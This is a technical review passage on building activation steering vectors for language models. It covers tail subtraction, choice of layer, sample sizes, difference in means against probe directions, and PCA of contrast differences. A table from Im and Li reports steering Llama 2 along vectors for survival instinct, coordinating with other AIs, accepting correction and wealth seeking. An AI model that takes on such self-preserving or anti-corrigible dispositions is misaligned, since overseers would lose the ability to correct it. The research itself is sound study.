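A boundary state contains other information besides the coming behaviour. At "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", the activation also reflects the question, the chat format and the fact that a noun should come next. To measure how much, Ye and colleagues ran the last question and the unfinished reply, which they call the tail, without the instruction and examples, and compared the resulting activation with the one from the full prompt. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.77 on Gemma, 0.82 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama. Most of the activation recorded on Gemma and Qwen would therefore have been present without any mention of dogs.

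Tail subtraction removes this shared part:

source activation = h(instruction + examples + tail) − h(tail)

Both activations come from the last token, and both texts end in the same words. The researcher then averages the differences as usual. Ordinary negative prompts match less closely, because Ye and colleagues replaced the instruction, the examples and the unfinished reply with neutral ones, so the final words differed too.

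For vectors built by averaging, success rose from 0.601 with ordinary negatives to 0.863 with tail subtraction on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen. With no subtraction, the scores were 0.288, 0.168 and 0.406. Vectors built from principal components also improved on all three models, by 0.09 to 0.12 over ordinary negatives. These are again the best scores from the grid, and the check on separate questions did not cover tail subtraction, so the true gains could be smaller.

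The method closely resembles that of Stolfo and colleagues, who also subtract the activations for the same request without the instruction, but it adds the examples and the unfinished reply. Both methods leave one text much longer than the other, which is the confound that spoiled the formality vector. The difference in length seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because a longer conversation before the question affects the last token far less than a longer answer would.

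For the formality vector, the researcher would write a prompt with an instruction to answer formally, three formal answers, a new question, and the first words of a reply, in that order. She would run the model on this prompt and then on only the new question and those first words, and subtract the second run's activations from the first's.

### The source layer

The layer has to be deep enough for the activations to represent the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of their contrast pairs in two dimensions at each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. The activations for "A" and "B" always formed separate groups, as expected for different tokens. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the network, often suddenly. For refusal, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A direction computed at layer 5 would probably have captured the difference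 between the letters and little about refusal.

A plot like this is a quick first check, but researchers usually choose a layer by trying several. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector at every layer, added it back at that layer, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. For all seven behaviours, steering worked best at or around layer 13 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. For each instruction, Stolfo and colleagues tested a subset of layers on held-out requests, checked the quality of the text, and did not steer if no layer helped.

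A researcher can compute a vector from one layer's activations and add it at another layer. Vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, and Panickssery and colleagues found that their layer-13 vectors also worked at other layers, with an even stronger effect at some earlier ones. Ye and colleagues therefore searched over the source layer and the layer of addition separately, with four candidate depths for each. A researcher with little time can use the same layer for both, starting with one slightly before the middle of the network.

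### How many examples

One pair can be enough, as Turner and colleagues showed with their wedding vector, but most researchers now use 50 to a few hundred. Panickssery and colleagues used 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues used 340.

A simple model shows why the benefit tails off. Suppose that the difference within each pair is the true vector, with length 1, plus random noise of length 5. Averaging n pairs shrinks the noise to about 5/√n, and the cosine similarity between the average and the true vector is roughly

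1 / √(1 + 25/n)

This gives 0.20 for one pair, 0.62 for 16, 0.89 for 100 and 0.97 for 400. Going from 1 pair to 100 changes the direction substantially, while adding another 300 changes it only slightly.

Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of his 36 datasets, then recomputed it from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the recomputed vector and the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and he chose 250 to be safe. Drawing the subsets from the same 500 pairs slightly inflates the similarity. Behaviours that were easy to steer needed fewer pairs than the others.

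Studies that measure the behaviour itself give similar numbers. In *VSPO* (2026), a vector for expertise improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after pruning removed many of their weights. Fifty examples of each kind worked about as well as 100 or the full set. On one coding benchmark, the share of answers that ended properly rose from 34.2% without steering to between 52.9% and 57.6%, depending on the sample size. Ye and colleagues got their tail-subtraction results from only 16 prompts per target, probably because closely matched pairs have less noise to average out.

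More examples also change the length of the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, while steering improved. The same model predicts the shrinkage, because random noise adds to the length of the average. The predicted length is about 5.1 with one pair, 1.1 with 100 and close to 1 with 400. In the 2025 study, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, and vectors from larger ones could be used at higher strengths before the text broke down. A researcher who adds pairs should therefore choose the steering strength again.

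## Difference in means, and how it differs from a linear probe

The simplest way to turn two sets of source activations into a direction is to average each set and subtract:

v_raw = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations from texts that show the behaviour and h⁻ for those from texts that lack it. Dividing v_raw by its length gives the direction v. The method needs no training and has no settings of its own. The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, whose weights also form a vector. The two vectors can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same activations, and the one that is better at detecting the behaviour may be worse at steering the model.

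### Paired and unpaired averages

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, subtracts within each contrast pair first and then averages the N differences. The order makes no difference:

(1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) = (1/N) Σ_i h_i⁺ − (1/N) Σ_i h_i⁻ = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

A researcher could shuffle her casual replies so that every formal reply had the wrong partner, and she would still get exactly the same vector. Pairs help only because they lead her to collect texts with matching topics. The unpaired formula does allow sets of different sizes, which is convenient when examples of the behaviour are scarce. (Eigenvector methods use the individual differences, so for them the pairing can change the result.)

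### What mean-centring removes

Jorgensen and colleagues, whose mean-centring uses general text as the negative set, justify it with a simple model of each activation in the target texts:

h_i = a_i f + b + n_i

Each activation is modelled as a_i f + b + n_i, where f is the vector representing the behaviour, a_i is how strongly the behaviour is present, and b is an offset shared by all activations. The remaining term, n_i, covers everything else and is assumed to average to zero. The average over the target texts is about af + b, where a is the average of a_i over those texts, and the average over general text is about b. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves about af.

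If b has length 50 and af is perpendicular to it with length 3, the cosine similarity between the uncentred average, b + af, and f is only 0.06. With an ordinary negative set, b appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so difference in means needs no separate centring. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that earlier contrastive methods, such as "Love" minus "Hate", already benefited from this cancellation.

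General text usually contains some of the behaviour too. If its average level is a₀, the difference in means is (a − a₀)f, which is shorter but points the same way. The assumption about n_i is more likely to fail, since it doesn't hold if the target texts share some other property.

They tested the benefit on six short tasks with GPT-J-6B, an older open model. They averaged activations over prompts with worked examples, added the result while the model processed a bare prompt such as "England:", and checked whether it replied "London". At layer 15, centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because the model did better at naming capitals and translating English to French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the strength of the offset at a layer did not seem to predict whether centring would help there, so the simple explanation is probably incomplete.

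### The procedure

The computation takes one run of the model per text and no gradients.

1. Choose a layer and a readout, and set aside some texts of both kinds for checking.
2. Run the unsteered model on each remaining text that shows the behaviour. Read the activation at the chosen layer, add it to a running total S⁺, and add one to a counter n⁺. If the readout covers several positions, average them within the text first, so that long texts don't count for more.
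3. Do the same for the texts without the behaviour, or for general text, to get S⁻ and n⁻. Keep both totals in 32-bit precision, because 16-bit sums lose small differences.
4. Compute v_raw = S⁺/n⁺ − S⁻/n⁻, and store its length ‖v_raw‖.
5. Compute the direction v = v_raw/‖v_raw‖.
6. Compute v·h for the texts set aside. The ones with the behaviour should score higher on average. If they don't, v reflects noise or some accident of the first set.
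7. While the model generates text, replace h with h + αv at the layer and positions to be steered.

A steering strength of α = ‖v_raw‖ moves the average activation for examples without the behaviour exactly onto the average for examples with it, so it is a natural first value to try. A paper that adds the raw difference with a multiplier of 1 uses this strength.

### Using a probe's weights as a direction

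A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation comes from a text with the behaviour:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Logistic regression adjusts the weight vector w and the constant c until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary where p is one half. To steer with the probe, a researcher scales w to length one and adds it like any other direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the same idea for a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the candidate "truth direction".

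The probe's vector has a simple relation to the mean difference. Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary within a class and in which directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, with unlimited data, logistic regression then gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻))

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the mean difference along directions where the activations vary a lot and enlarges it along directions where they vary little. The two vectors would point the same way if the activations varied equally in every direction, but real activations don't.

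A probe's direction also depends on how long it trains. Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the mean difference, but later steps can turn the vector away from it. A probe stopped early or trained with a strong penalty on large weights should therefore stay closer to the mean difference than one trained to convergence. As a result, two papers that both steer with "a probe direction" may be using rather different vectors.

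With typical amounts of data, the fully trained probe is also poorly determined. Two hundred contrast pairs give 400 activations, each with 3,584 entries in a model such as Qwen2.5-7B. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate 400 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. The estimate of Σ also has no inverse, so the probe's direction depends on the classifier's settings as well as the data.

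### A case in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries. Their average is (3, 1) for formal replies and (1, 0) for casual ones. Within each class, the two entries vary independently, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. For example, the first entry might depend on both formality and topic, and the second on little besides formality.

The mean difference is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) at length one. The classifier divides each entry of the difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), or (0.12, 0.99) at length one. The angle between the two directions is about 56°.

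The classifier's direction is better for detecting formality. If both classes are normally distributed and equally common, a threshold along it labels 87% of replies correctly, compared with 73% for the mean difference. It is more accurate because it gives little weight to the first entry, which varies much more with topic than with formality.

To turn a casual reply into a formal one, the researcher starts from the casual average, (1, 0). Adding 2.24 units along the mean difference takes it to (3, 1), the formal average. Adding 2.24 units along the classifier's direction takes it to (1.28, 2.22). This barely changes the first entry, which formality changes most, and puts the second about 2.4 standard deviations above the formal average. A smaller strength of 1.24 gives (1.15, 1.23). The classifier gives this point the same score as the formal average, but the two are 1.86 units apart, and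 no other strength along this direction gets closer.

Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the two entries. Suppose that they read formality along a direction β. Moving the activation one unit along a direction v then changes what they read by β·v:

| β, the direction that later layers read | Change per unit along the mean difference | Change per unit along the classifier's direction |
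|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.32 | −0.61 |

If later layers read only the first entry, adding the classifier's vector has about a seventh of the effect of adding the difference in means. If they read only the second entry, it has twice the effect. If they read the first entry minus the second, it makes the reply less formal. So the vector that is better for detection can be worse for steering, depending on what later layers read.

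Marks and Tegmark describe the same problem for truth. If another property varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression learns a direction w that is tilted away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. This improves the classification, but w is no longer the direction along which the model represents truth.

### The arguments for the mean difference

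Nora Belrose generalised this in EleutherAI's *diff in means* (2023). The result assumes only that later layers read the behaviour as β·h plus a constant, with β unknown, and that this reading predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. Then β·v_raw must be positive. Otherwise the reading would on average be no higher for texts with the behaviour than for texts without it, and a constant guess would do at least as well under any standard classification loss.

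The mean difference is therefore "worst-case optimal" in the sense that adding it moves the reading the right way for every β that meets the assumption. Any other direction moves the reading the wrong way for at least one such β, as (0.71, −0.71) shows for the classifier in the example.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect. If β is almost at right angles to the mean difference, the effect may be too small to notice. Belrose also points out that if β is known, the best vector to add is β itself. A probe is in a sense an attempt to estimate β, but the weights that best predict the labels need not be the ones the model uses. The theorem also assumes a linear readout, which the model's later layers only approximate. It does not cover whether the steered text stays readable.

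A related result is that neutralising the mean-difference direction is necessary and sufficient to make a binary concept undetectable to every linear classifier. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting each activation's component along (0.89, 0.45) makes the two class averages coincide, so no linear classifier can beat guessing. Subtracting the component along the classifier's direction instead leaves the averages 1.86 units apart. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* extends the worst-case argument to this kind of erasure. *MidSteer*, a 2026 paper, proves that standard steering used to erase a concept is a special case of the optimal method.

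Im and Li argue from contrast pairs instead. They look for the one vector that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, by minimising the average of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

where v can have any length. An average always minimises squared error, so the answer is the mean difference. The proof takes a few lines and needs almost no assumptions about the data, but it is a theorem about distances between activations. It treats a unit of error as equally bad in every direction, although the model might hardly respond to a large shift in one direction and respond strongly to a small shift in another. Only experiments can settle whether the closest match in activations gives the best steering.

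### Experiments that compare the two

Marks and Tegmark computed both kinds of vector from true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The prompt gave two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and left a third for Llama 2 to judge. If the third statement was false, Marks and Tegmark added the vector to the activations at the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted the vector. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model judges the altered statements as confidently as unaltered ones with the opposite truth value.

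In the 13B model, the mean-difference vector from the city statements scored 0.77 for making false statements look true and 0.90 for making true statements look false. The logistic regression vector scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two classified the vocabulary statements with about equal accuracy. In the 70B model the advantage disappeared, as the mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99. Across four truth datasets and two models, the mean difference did best in seven of the eight combinations.

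Part of the gap may be due to the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. In the two-dimensional example, that rule gives the mean difference a length of 2.24 and the classifier's vector a length of 1.24. The larger the angle between a probe's direction and the mean difference, the shorter the probe's vector, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

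A large effect is also only weak evidence that a vector represents truth. In the 13B model, the mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely last words, which had nothing to do with truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true vocabulary statements are also more probable as text.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, adding every vector to the residual stream at layer 13. For multiple-choice questions, they used separate validation questions to pick a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, then measured the average probability of the target answer. For free text, they used a multiplier of 1, had GPT-4 rate the answers, and measured the difference in ratings between adding the vector and subtracting it.

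| Behaviour | Multiple choice, mean difference | Multiple choice, classifier | Free text, mean difference | Free text, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9% | 41.7% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Accepting correction | 85.7% | 79.5% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 65.1% | 54.0% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
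| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference did best in all seven multiple-choice comparisons. However, for the one behaviour that Im and Li plotted, acceptance of correction, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction but was much shorter. Multipliers were capped at 3, so the comparison may have been unfair. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction, following inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method by Kenneth Li and co-authors. But ITI uses probes to choose particular attention heads and then shifts their outputs, so these results do not test ITI as a whole.

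The free-text results are less favourable to the mean difference than Im and Li's summary suggests. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier's average effect was larger (1.65 points against 1.09), mainly because it did much better on accepting correction.

Im and Li also found that, on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. This makes sense if the mean difference is long enough to move an average negative activation to the positive average, because it then moves an already positive activation past that average. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the formal average from (3, 1) to (5, 2).

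*SwordBench* (2026) compares similar methods on image representations. Simple statistical methods often steered better on cleaner data, even though their detection scores were lower. Trained classifiers did better on real-world data with entangled properties. Neither group steered perfectly, and difference in means was not the best method on the simple tasks. *SwordBench* did not test language models, but its results also suggest that the best estimator depends on the data.

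Difference in means is the sensible default because it takes little compute, is stable with little data and is easy to implement correctly. The evidence that its direction is better than a probe's is weaker than it looks, since neither language-model comparison used vectors of equal length.

### Contrastive activation addition in free text

A vector that outperforms a probe may still work poorly. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues tested the layer-13 vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat with a multiplier of 2. In one example, they asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorise the change when the question offered two lettered answers, but when the same question had no answer options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

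To measure this more systematically, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, each with two continuations written by GPT-4, one that showed the behaviour and one that did not. A good vector should make the first kind more likely and the second less likely. They rescaled the log-likelihoods and focused on the cases where the unsteered model was furthest from the desired preference. In the most difficult quarter, the vector for accepting correction lowered the scores of unwanted continuations by 0.04, but also lowered those of wanted ones by 0.01. The vector for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, lowered them by 0.05 and 0.02, so it mostly made both kinds less likely. The sycophancy vector changed both by only 0.01. The best contrastive result came from subtracting a hallucination vector, which raised the scores of truthful continuations by 0.03 and lowered those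 of false ones by 0.04. ITI, tested only on truthfulness, shifted each by 0.08 in the desired direction.

These results are evidence against the claim that vectors from multiple-choice pairs transfer to ordinary text, but they are little evidence against averaging itself. All the contrastive vectors came from activations at an answer letter, and Pres and colleagues did not compute a mean difference from free text or vary the steering strength. They acknowledge that Llama might not write like GPT-4, which makes small changes in the likelihood of GPT-4's text harder to interpret.

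Their method can also detect an effect that doesn't show in the generated text. In one case the model, steered towards myopia, still wrote that it would take "the latter option" and wait a year for a better car. In the unsteered model, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely next words. Steering raised its probability to 0.39, level with "latter", so another random sample could easily have picked it instead.

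### Steering with one hundred preference pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, used difference in means to make models better at mathematics and programming, a harder goal than changing their tone. Their method, PALRS, starts from 100 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They ran five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the answers without the questions and recorded activations at the chat-format tokens that follow each answer. They then computed the mean difference between the preferred and rejected answers for each of these token positions and each layer from 30% to 90% of the way through the network.

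They chose the candidate whose dot product with the average activation on preferred answers was largest in absolute value. This criterion is odd in light of mean-centring, because that average includes the shared offset. They then scaled the chosen vector to the length of the average activation and added 0.2 to 0.8 times the result.

Scores rose for all five models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.72 to 0.82 and OLMo 2 7B from 0.75 to 0.77. On HumanEval, a programming test, Mistral 7B went from 0.15 to 0.23. The gain averaged about 7 percentage points on both tests. Scores on five general benchmarks mostly changed little, though the mathematics vector lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on one of them by about 5 points.

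The two baselines were weak. One was the unsteered model, and the other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the weights to favour preferred answers, on the same 100 pairs. DPO training made fewer than 40 updates (three passes through 100 pairs, with at least eight pairs per update) at a learning rate of only one millionth. The DPO models may have barely differed from the originals, so beating them is little evidence of how the method would compare with DPO on a normal amount of data. La Cava and Tagarelli report no comparison with a prompt that asks the model to work carefully, a random vector of the same length, or a probe trained on the same activations.

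They also used a grid search to choose the random sample of pairs, the token position, the layer and the strength, and they don't mention a separate set of questions for this search. The tests used small subsets of the benchmarks. On 100 questions, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so the best of many settings could look several points better than it is by luck. The reported time on the 3B model, 31 seconds compared with 300 for DPO, presumably excludes the search.

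One of the paper's examples shows how a better score can mislead. A dentist drills 4 of James's 30 teeth and caps 7 more than he drills, and the question asks what percentage he fixes. The correct calculation is 4 + 11 = 15 teeth, or 50%. The steered 1B model subtracted 4 and then 11 from 30. This gives the number of teeth the dentist did not fix, which is also 15, so the final answer was right. A useful control would be to shuffle the preferred and rejected labels, compute new vectors and run the same grid search. Any gain that remained would come from the search rather than the preferences.

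## Eigenvectors of activation differences, and an algorithm that imitates an autoencoder

Difference in means averages the differences within contrast pairs and ignores how those differences vary from pair to pair. Other methods compute a direction from both the average and the variation. Li and colleagues derived one such method in 2025 by working out which features they would have chosen from a hypothetical SAE. The resulting calculation is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most.

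### Principal components of differences

Write δ_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ for the difference within contrast pair i, and put the N differences side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The aim is to find the unit vector u for which the squared components of the differences add up to the largest total:

Σ_i (δ_i·u)² = ‖Aᵀu‖² = uᵀAAᵀu

The eigenvector of AAᵀ with the largest eigenvalue gives the largest total. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) The second eigenvector gives the largest total among vectors at right angles to the first, and so on.

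Zou and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 as linear artificial tomography. They put each text into a template that asks the model how much of a concept, such as honesty, the text contains, and record the activation at the last token. They then take the difference between the activations in each pair and use the first principal component of these differences as the direction.

Reversing a pair turns δ_i into −δ_i, which has the same square, so the calculation needs no labels. This is useful when nobody knows which text in a pair shows the behaviour. For the same reason, the calculation can't distinguish u from −u, and a researcher who wants more formal replies will get more casual ones if she picks the wrong sign. If she has labelled pairs, she can compute the average difference δ̄ (the v_raw of difference in means) and flip u if u·δ̄ is negative. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces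 for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its version of Zou and colleagues' method.

Standard PCA software first centres its inputs by subtracting their average. If the inputs are the differences, this removes δ̄, which is all that difference in means keeps. For example, if four differences are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the top eigenvector of AAᵀ is (1, 0), the direction they share. Centring makes every first entry zero, so PCA returns (0, 1) instead. One remedy is to centre each pair by subtracting its midpoint from both activations. This leaves δ_i/2 and −δ_i/2, which average to zero, so PCA's own centring changes nothing and PCA returns the top eigenvector of AAᵀ.

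Even without this mistake, the top eigenvector can miss the behaviour. The matrix splits into two parts:

AAᵀ = N(δ̄δ̄ᵀ + C)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the differences. The top eigenvector is guaranteed to be close to δ̄ only if the first part dominates. For example, the differences could be (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The first entry might represent formality, which rises by one unit in every pair, and the second subject matter, which varies a lot within pairs but in no consistent direction. The average is (1, 0). AAᵀ has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top eigenvector is (0, 1), and steering along it changes the subject matter but not the formality. We also can't use the average to choose the eigenvector's sign here, because the two are perpendicular.

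Xenos and colleagues compared the eigenvector with difference in means. For the eigenvector, they subtracted the average negative activation from each positive activation instead of subtracting within pairs, but the same split applies. One test was AxBench, in which a judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including a given concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three. On Qwen3-8B, the eigenvector scored 0.33 and difference in means scored 0.41. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.44 and 0.48. Difference in means also did better for personality traits and for emotions on all three models they tested, although the smallest gap was half a point out of 100. These results aren't decisive, but they give no reason to prefer the eigenvector when the pairs have labels.

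### Two texts for each maths problem

To improve mathematical reasoning, Li and colleagues drew 100 random problems from the MathOAI dataset and had GPT-4.1 write two texts for each. The verbal text describes the steps without symbols or calculations, and they prompted GPT-4.1 to use as many words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait" in it as possible. The symbolic text contains only the calculations. For 5⁵ ÷ 5⁴ − 5³ + 5² · 5¹, the verbal text describes first simplifying the terms with the same base, while the symbolic text reduces the expression to 5 − 125 + 125 = 5.

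The first version of their method uses an SAE. They ran the model on both texts, encoded every activation at one layer, and averaged each feature's value over the tokens of each text. If x_j is the average of feature j in the verbal text and y_j its average in the symbolic text, the feature's score is

s_j = average over the problems of |x_j − y_j|

They subtracted the averages instead of adding them to remove features that are active in any text. A feature for commas might average 6 in both texts, and a feature for numeric expressions 0.5 in the verbal text and 5 in the symbolic one. Adding the averages would rank the comma feature first, by 12 to 5.5, while subtracting them gives the comma feature 0 and the numeric feature 4.5. In DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, the version of Llama that DeepSeek tuned for reasoning, two comma features were about equally active in both texts. A feature for statements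 relating variables was much more active in the verbal texts, and one for numeric expressions was much more active in the symbolic texts.

The same subtraction could remove the features they were looking for. Both texts work through the same problem, so a feature that represents planning the next step might be equally active in both and cancel out, as the features for commas do. The subtraction leaves the difference between writing mathematics in words and writing it in symbols, which may or may not have much to do with reasoning well.

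To steer, they picked one feature from the top of the ranking and added its decoder vector d_j, multiplied by s_j and by a second factor of at most 0.5. When this factor was above 0.5, the model wrote many meaningless answers.

### The derivation without an SAE

The second version starts from the equation for an SAE and removes, one step at a time, everything that requires having one.

1. An SAE describes each activation as h = b + Σ_j z_j d_j + e, where b is the decoder's bias and e the reconstruction error.
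2. Averaging over the tokens of the verbal text gives x = b + Σ_j x_j d_j + e_x. The symbolic text gives y = b + Σ_j y_j d_j + e_y.
3. Subtracting cancels the bias and leaves δ = x − y = Σ_j (x_j − y_j) d_j + (e_x − e_y). Li and colleagues assume that the error is about the same at every token, so they drop the last term.
4. They assume sparsity, meaning that a small number of features account for nearly all of the sum.
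5. They assume that the decoder vectors of those features are at right angles to one another. Each has length one, so taking the dot product of δ with d_k removes every term except one: δ·d_k = x_k − y_k.
6. The score of feature k is therefore the average of |δ_i·d_k| over the problems. The left side of step 5 contains only activations and d_k, so the encoder is no longer needed.
7. Without an SAE, the vectors d_k are unknown too. Li and colleagues search over all unit vectors u instead, and replace the absolute values by squares, which turns the problem into maximising uᵀAAᵀu.

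The solution is the top eigenvector of AAᵀ, which is also what PCA on centred pairs returns. The eigenvectors after it are further candidates, like the lower-ranked features in the SAE version. Li and colleagues computed x and y from layer 15, tried the eigenvectors with the ten largest eigenvalues, and added one of them to the activations at a strength of at most 0.5.

Finding the eigenvectors takes little compute. For activations with 4,096 entries, AAᵀ has almost 17 million entries, but there is no need to build it. With 100 problems, AᵀA is only 100 by 100, and if w is one of its eigenvectors, Aw scaled to length one is the corresponding eigenvector of AAᵀ.

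Li and colleagues also argue that 50 to 100 problems are enough and that too many would do harm. AAᵀ has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so they treat N as a limit on how many features the imaginary SAE uses, and they expect a large N to make it less sparse. N does limit the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but it doesn't follow that a large N does harm. Extra problems mostly add small eigenvalues, which nobody uses, and improve the estimate of the large ones.

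### Evidence for the assumptions

To test sparsity, Li and colleagues reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 9B from only the most active features. Ten features recovered over 90% of the activation's length, and 3,584 recovered about 99%.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the derivation requires the differences to be sparse, and they tested whole activations. Suppose an activation consists of a shared offset of length 50 and a part of length 3 that distinguishes verbal from symbolic text. A reconstruction with 90% of the activation's length could still be off by 5 units or more, which exceeds the 3 units that distinguish the texts. Much of the reconstruction also comes from the features that are strongest in every text, and the subtraction removes those features.

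To test orthogonality, they computed the cosine similarities among the top 150 decoder vectors of the DeepSeek SAE and found nearly all of them close to zero. This is good evidence that most pairs of features are nearly orthogonal, but step 5 adds up a feature's overlaps with all the others. If the typical overlap is 0.05 and 150 features change by similar amounts with random signs, the total error is about 0.05 × √150 ≈ 0.6 times the change in one feature. With only ten such features, it would be about 0.15 times. The orthogonality assumption therefore depends on the sparsity assumption.

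Dropping the reconstruction error may be the least realistic step, since an SAE could easily reconstruct ordinary words better than formulas. This doesn't change what the algorithm computes, because it uses the real activations, and δ still includes whatever the SAE would have missed. The eigenvector may therefore contain something that no SAE feature does, which could make it better for steering but a worse imitation of a feature.

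### When an eigenvector is not a feature

Switching from absolute values to squares can change which direction ranks first. Suppose that over four problems the differences along one feature are 5, 5, 5 and 5, and along another they are 9, −9, 0 and 0. The absolute values add up to 20 and 18, so the SAE version ranks the first feature higher. The squares add up to 100 and 162, so the top eigenvector points along the second feature. A few problems with large differences can therefore outweigh a smaller, consistent difference.

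A larger problem is that the search covers all unit vectors, so the top eigenvector can be any mixture of features, whereas an SAE offers a fixed list of candidates. The top eigenvector equals a feature only if the features vary independently across the pairs. If one feature always changes by 3 when another changes by 2, the top eigenvector is (0.83, 0.55), a mixture of the two, and neither feature is itself an eigenvector. Two independent features with equally large differences are also hard to separate, because every mixture of them has the same eigenvalue.

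A constant difference has the same effect. If a verbal feature is 3 units higher in every verbal text and a symbolic feature is 2 units lower, the top eigenvector is (0.83, −0.55). The method is meant to find features like these, which differ reliably between the two kinds of text, but the eigenvector merges them with opposite signs. Adding this eigenvector increases the verbal feature and reduces the symbolic one. In the SAE version, a researcher could increase the symbolic feature alone.

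Li and colleagues measured how closely the two versions match by comparing the top 50 eigenvectors with every decoder vector. On DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, the highest cosine similarity was 0.52, between the third eigenvector and a feature for polynomials, and the next highest was 0.33. Chance would produce much less, since the highest similarity among 1.5 million pairs of random vectors in that space would be around 0.08. But 0.52 is still far from an exact match, because it means the feature accounts for about 27% of the eigenvector's squared length.

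On Gemma 2 9B the best match was 0.48, between the second eigenvector and a feature whose label refers to cells and biology. The first eigenvector was closest to a feature labelled as variations of the word "offer", at 0.36. Li and colleagues had earlier given that feature as an example of an irrelevant feature that subtraction should remove. Either the label is wrong or the first eigenvector contains a good deal of what they wanted to exclude.

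For the DeepSeek SAE, they also replaced the score that the derivation starts from, because it ranked many noise features highly. They suspect this happened because the SAE was trained on a single corpus. The new score is |average of (x_j − y_j)|, which takes the absolute value after averaging. With this score, the quantity to maximise in step 7 is |Σ_i δ_i·u| = N|δ̄·u|, and the unit vector that maximises it is δ̄/‖δ̄‖. This is the normalised difference in means, so by their own reasoning, difference in means is the SAE-free equivalent of the rule they used on this model.

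The first eigenvector may be close to the mean difference in this case, because text without symbols and text without words are so unlike each other that δ̄δ̄ᵀ probably dominates AAᵀ. A dot product between the two directions would show whether they are close, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

### Results on four mathematics tests

Li and colleagues tested the eigenvectors on DeepSeek-Llama3-8B and on a 1.5-billion-parameter, Qwen-based DeepSeek reasoning model that had no SAE. They tested SAE features on DeepSeek-Llama3-8B and two ordinary instruction-tuned models. The tests were 300 questions from GSM8K, the level 3 and 4 problems from MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), the high-school mathematics questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and MathOAI. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether the answers were correct.

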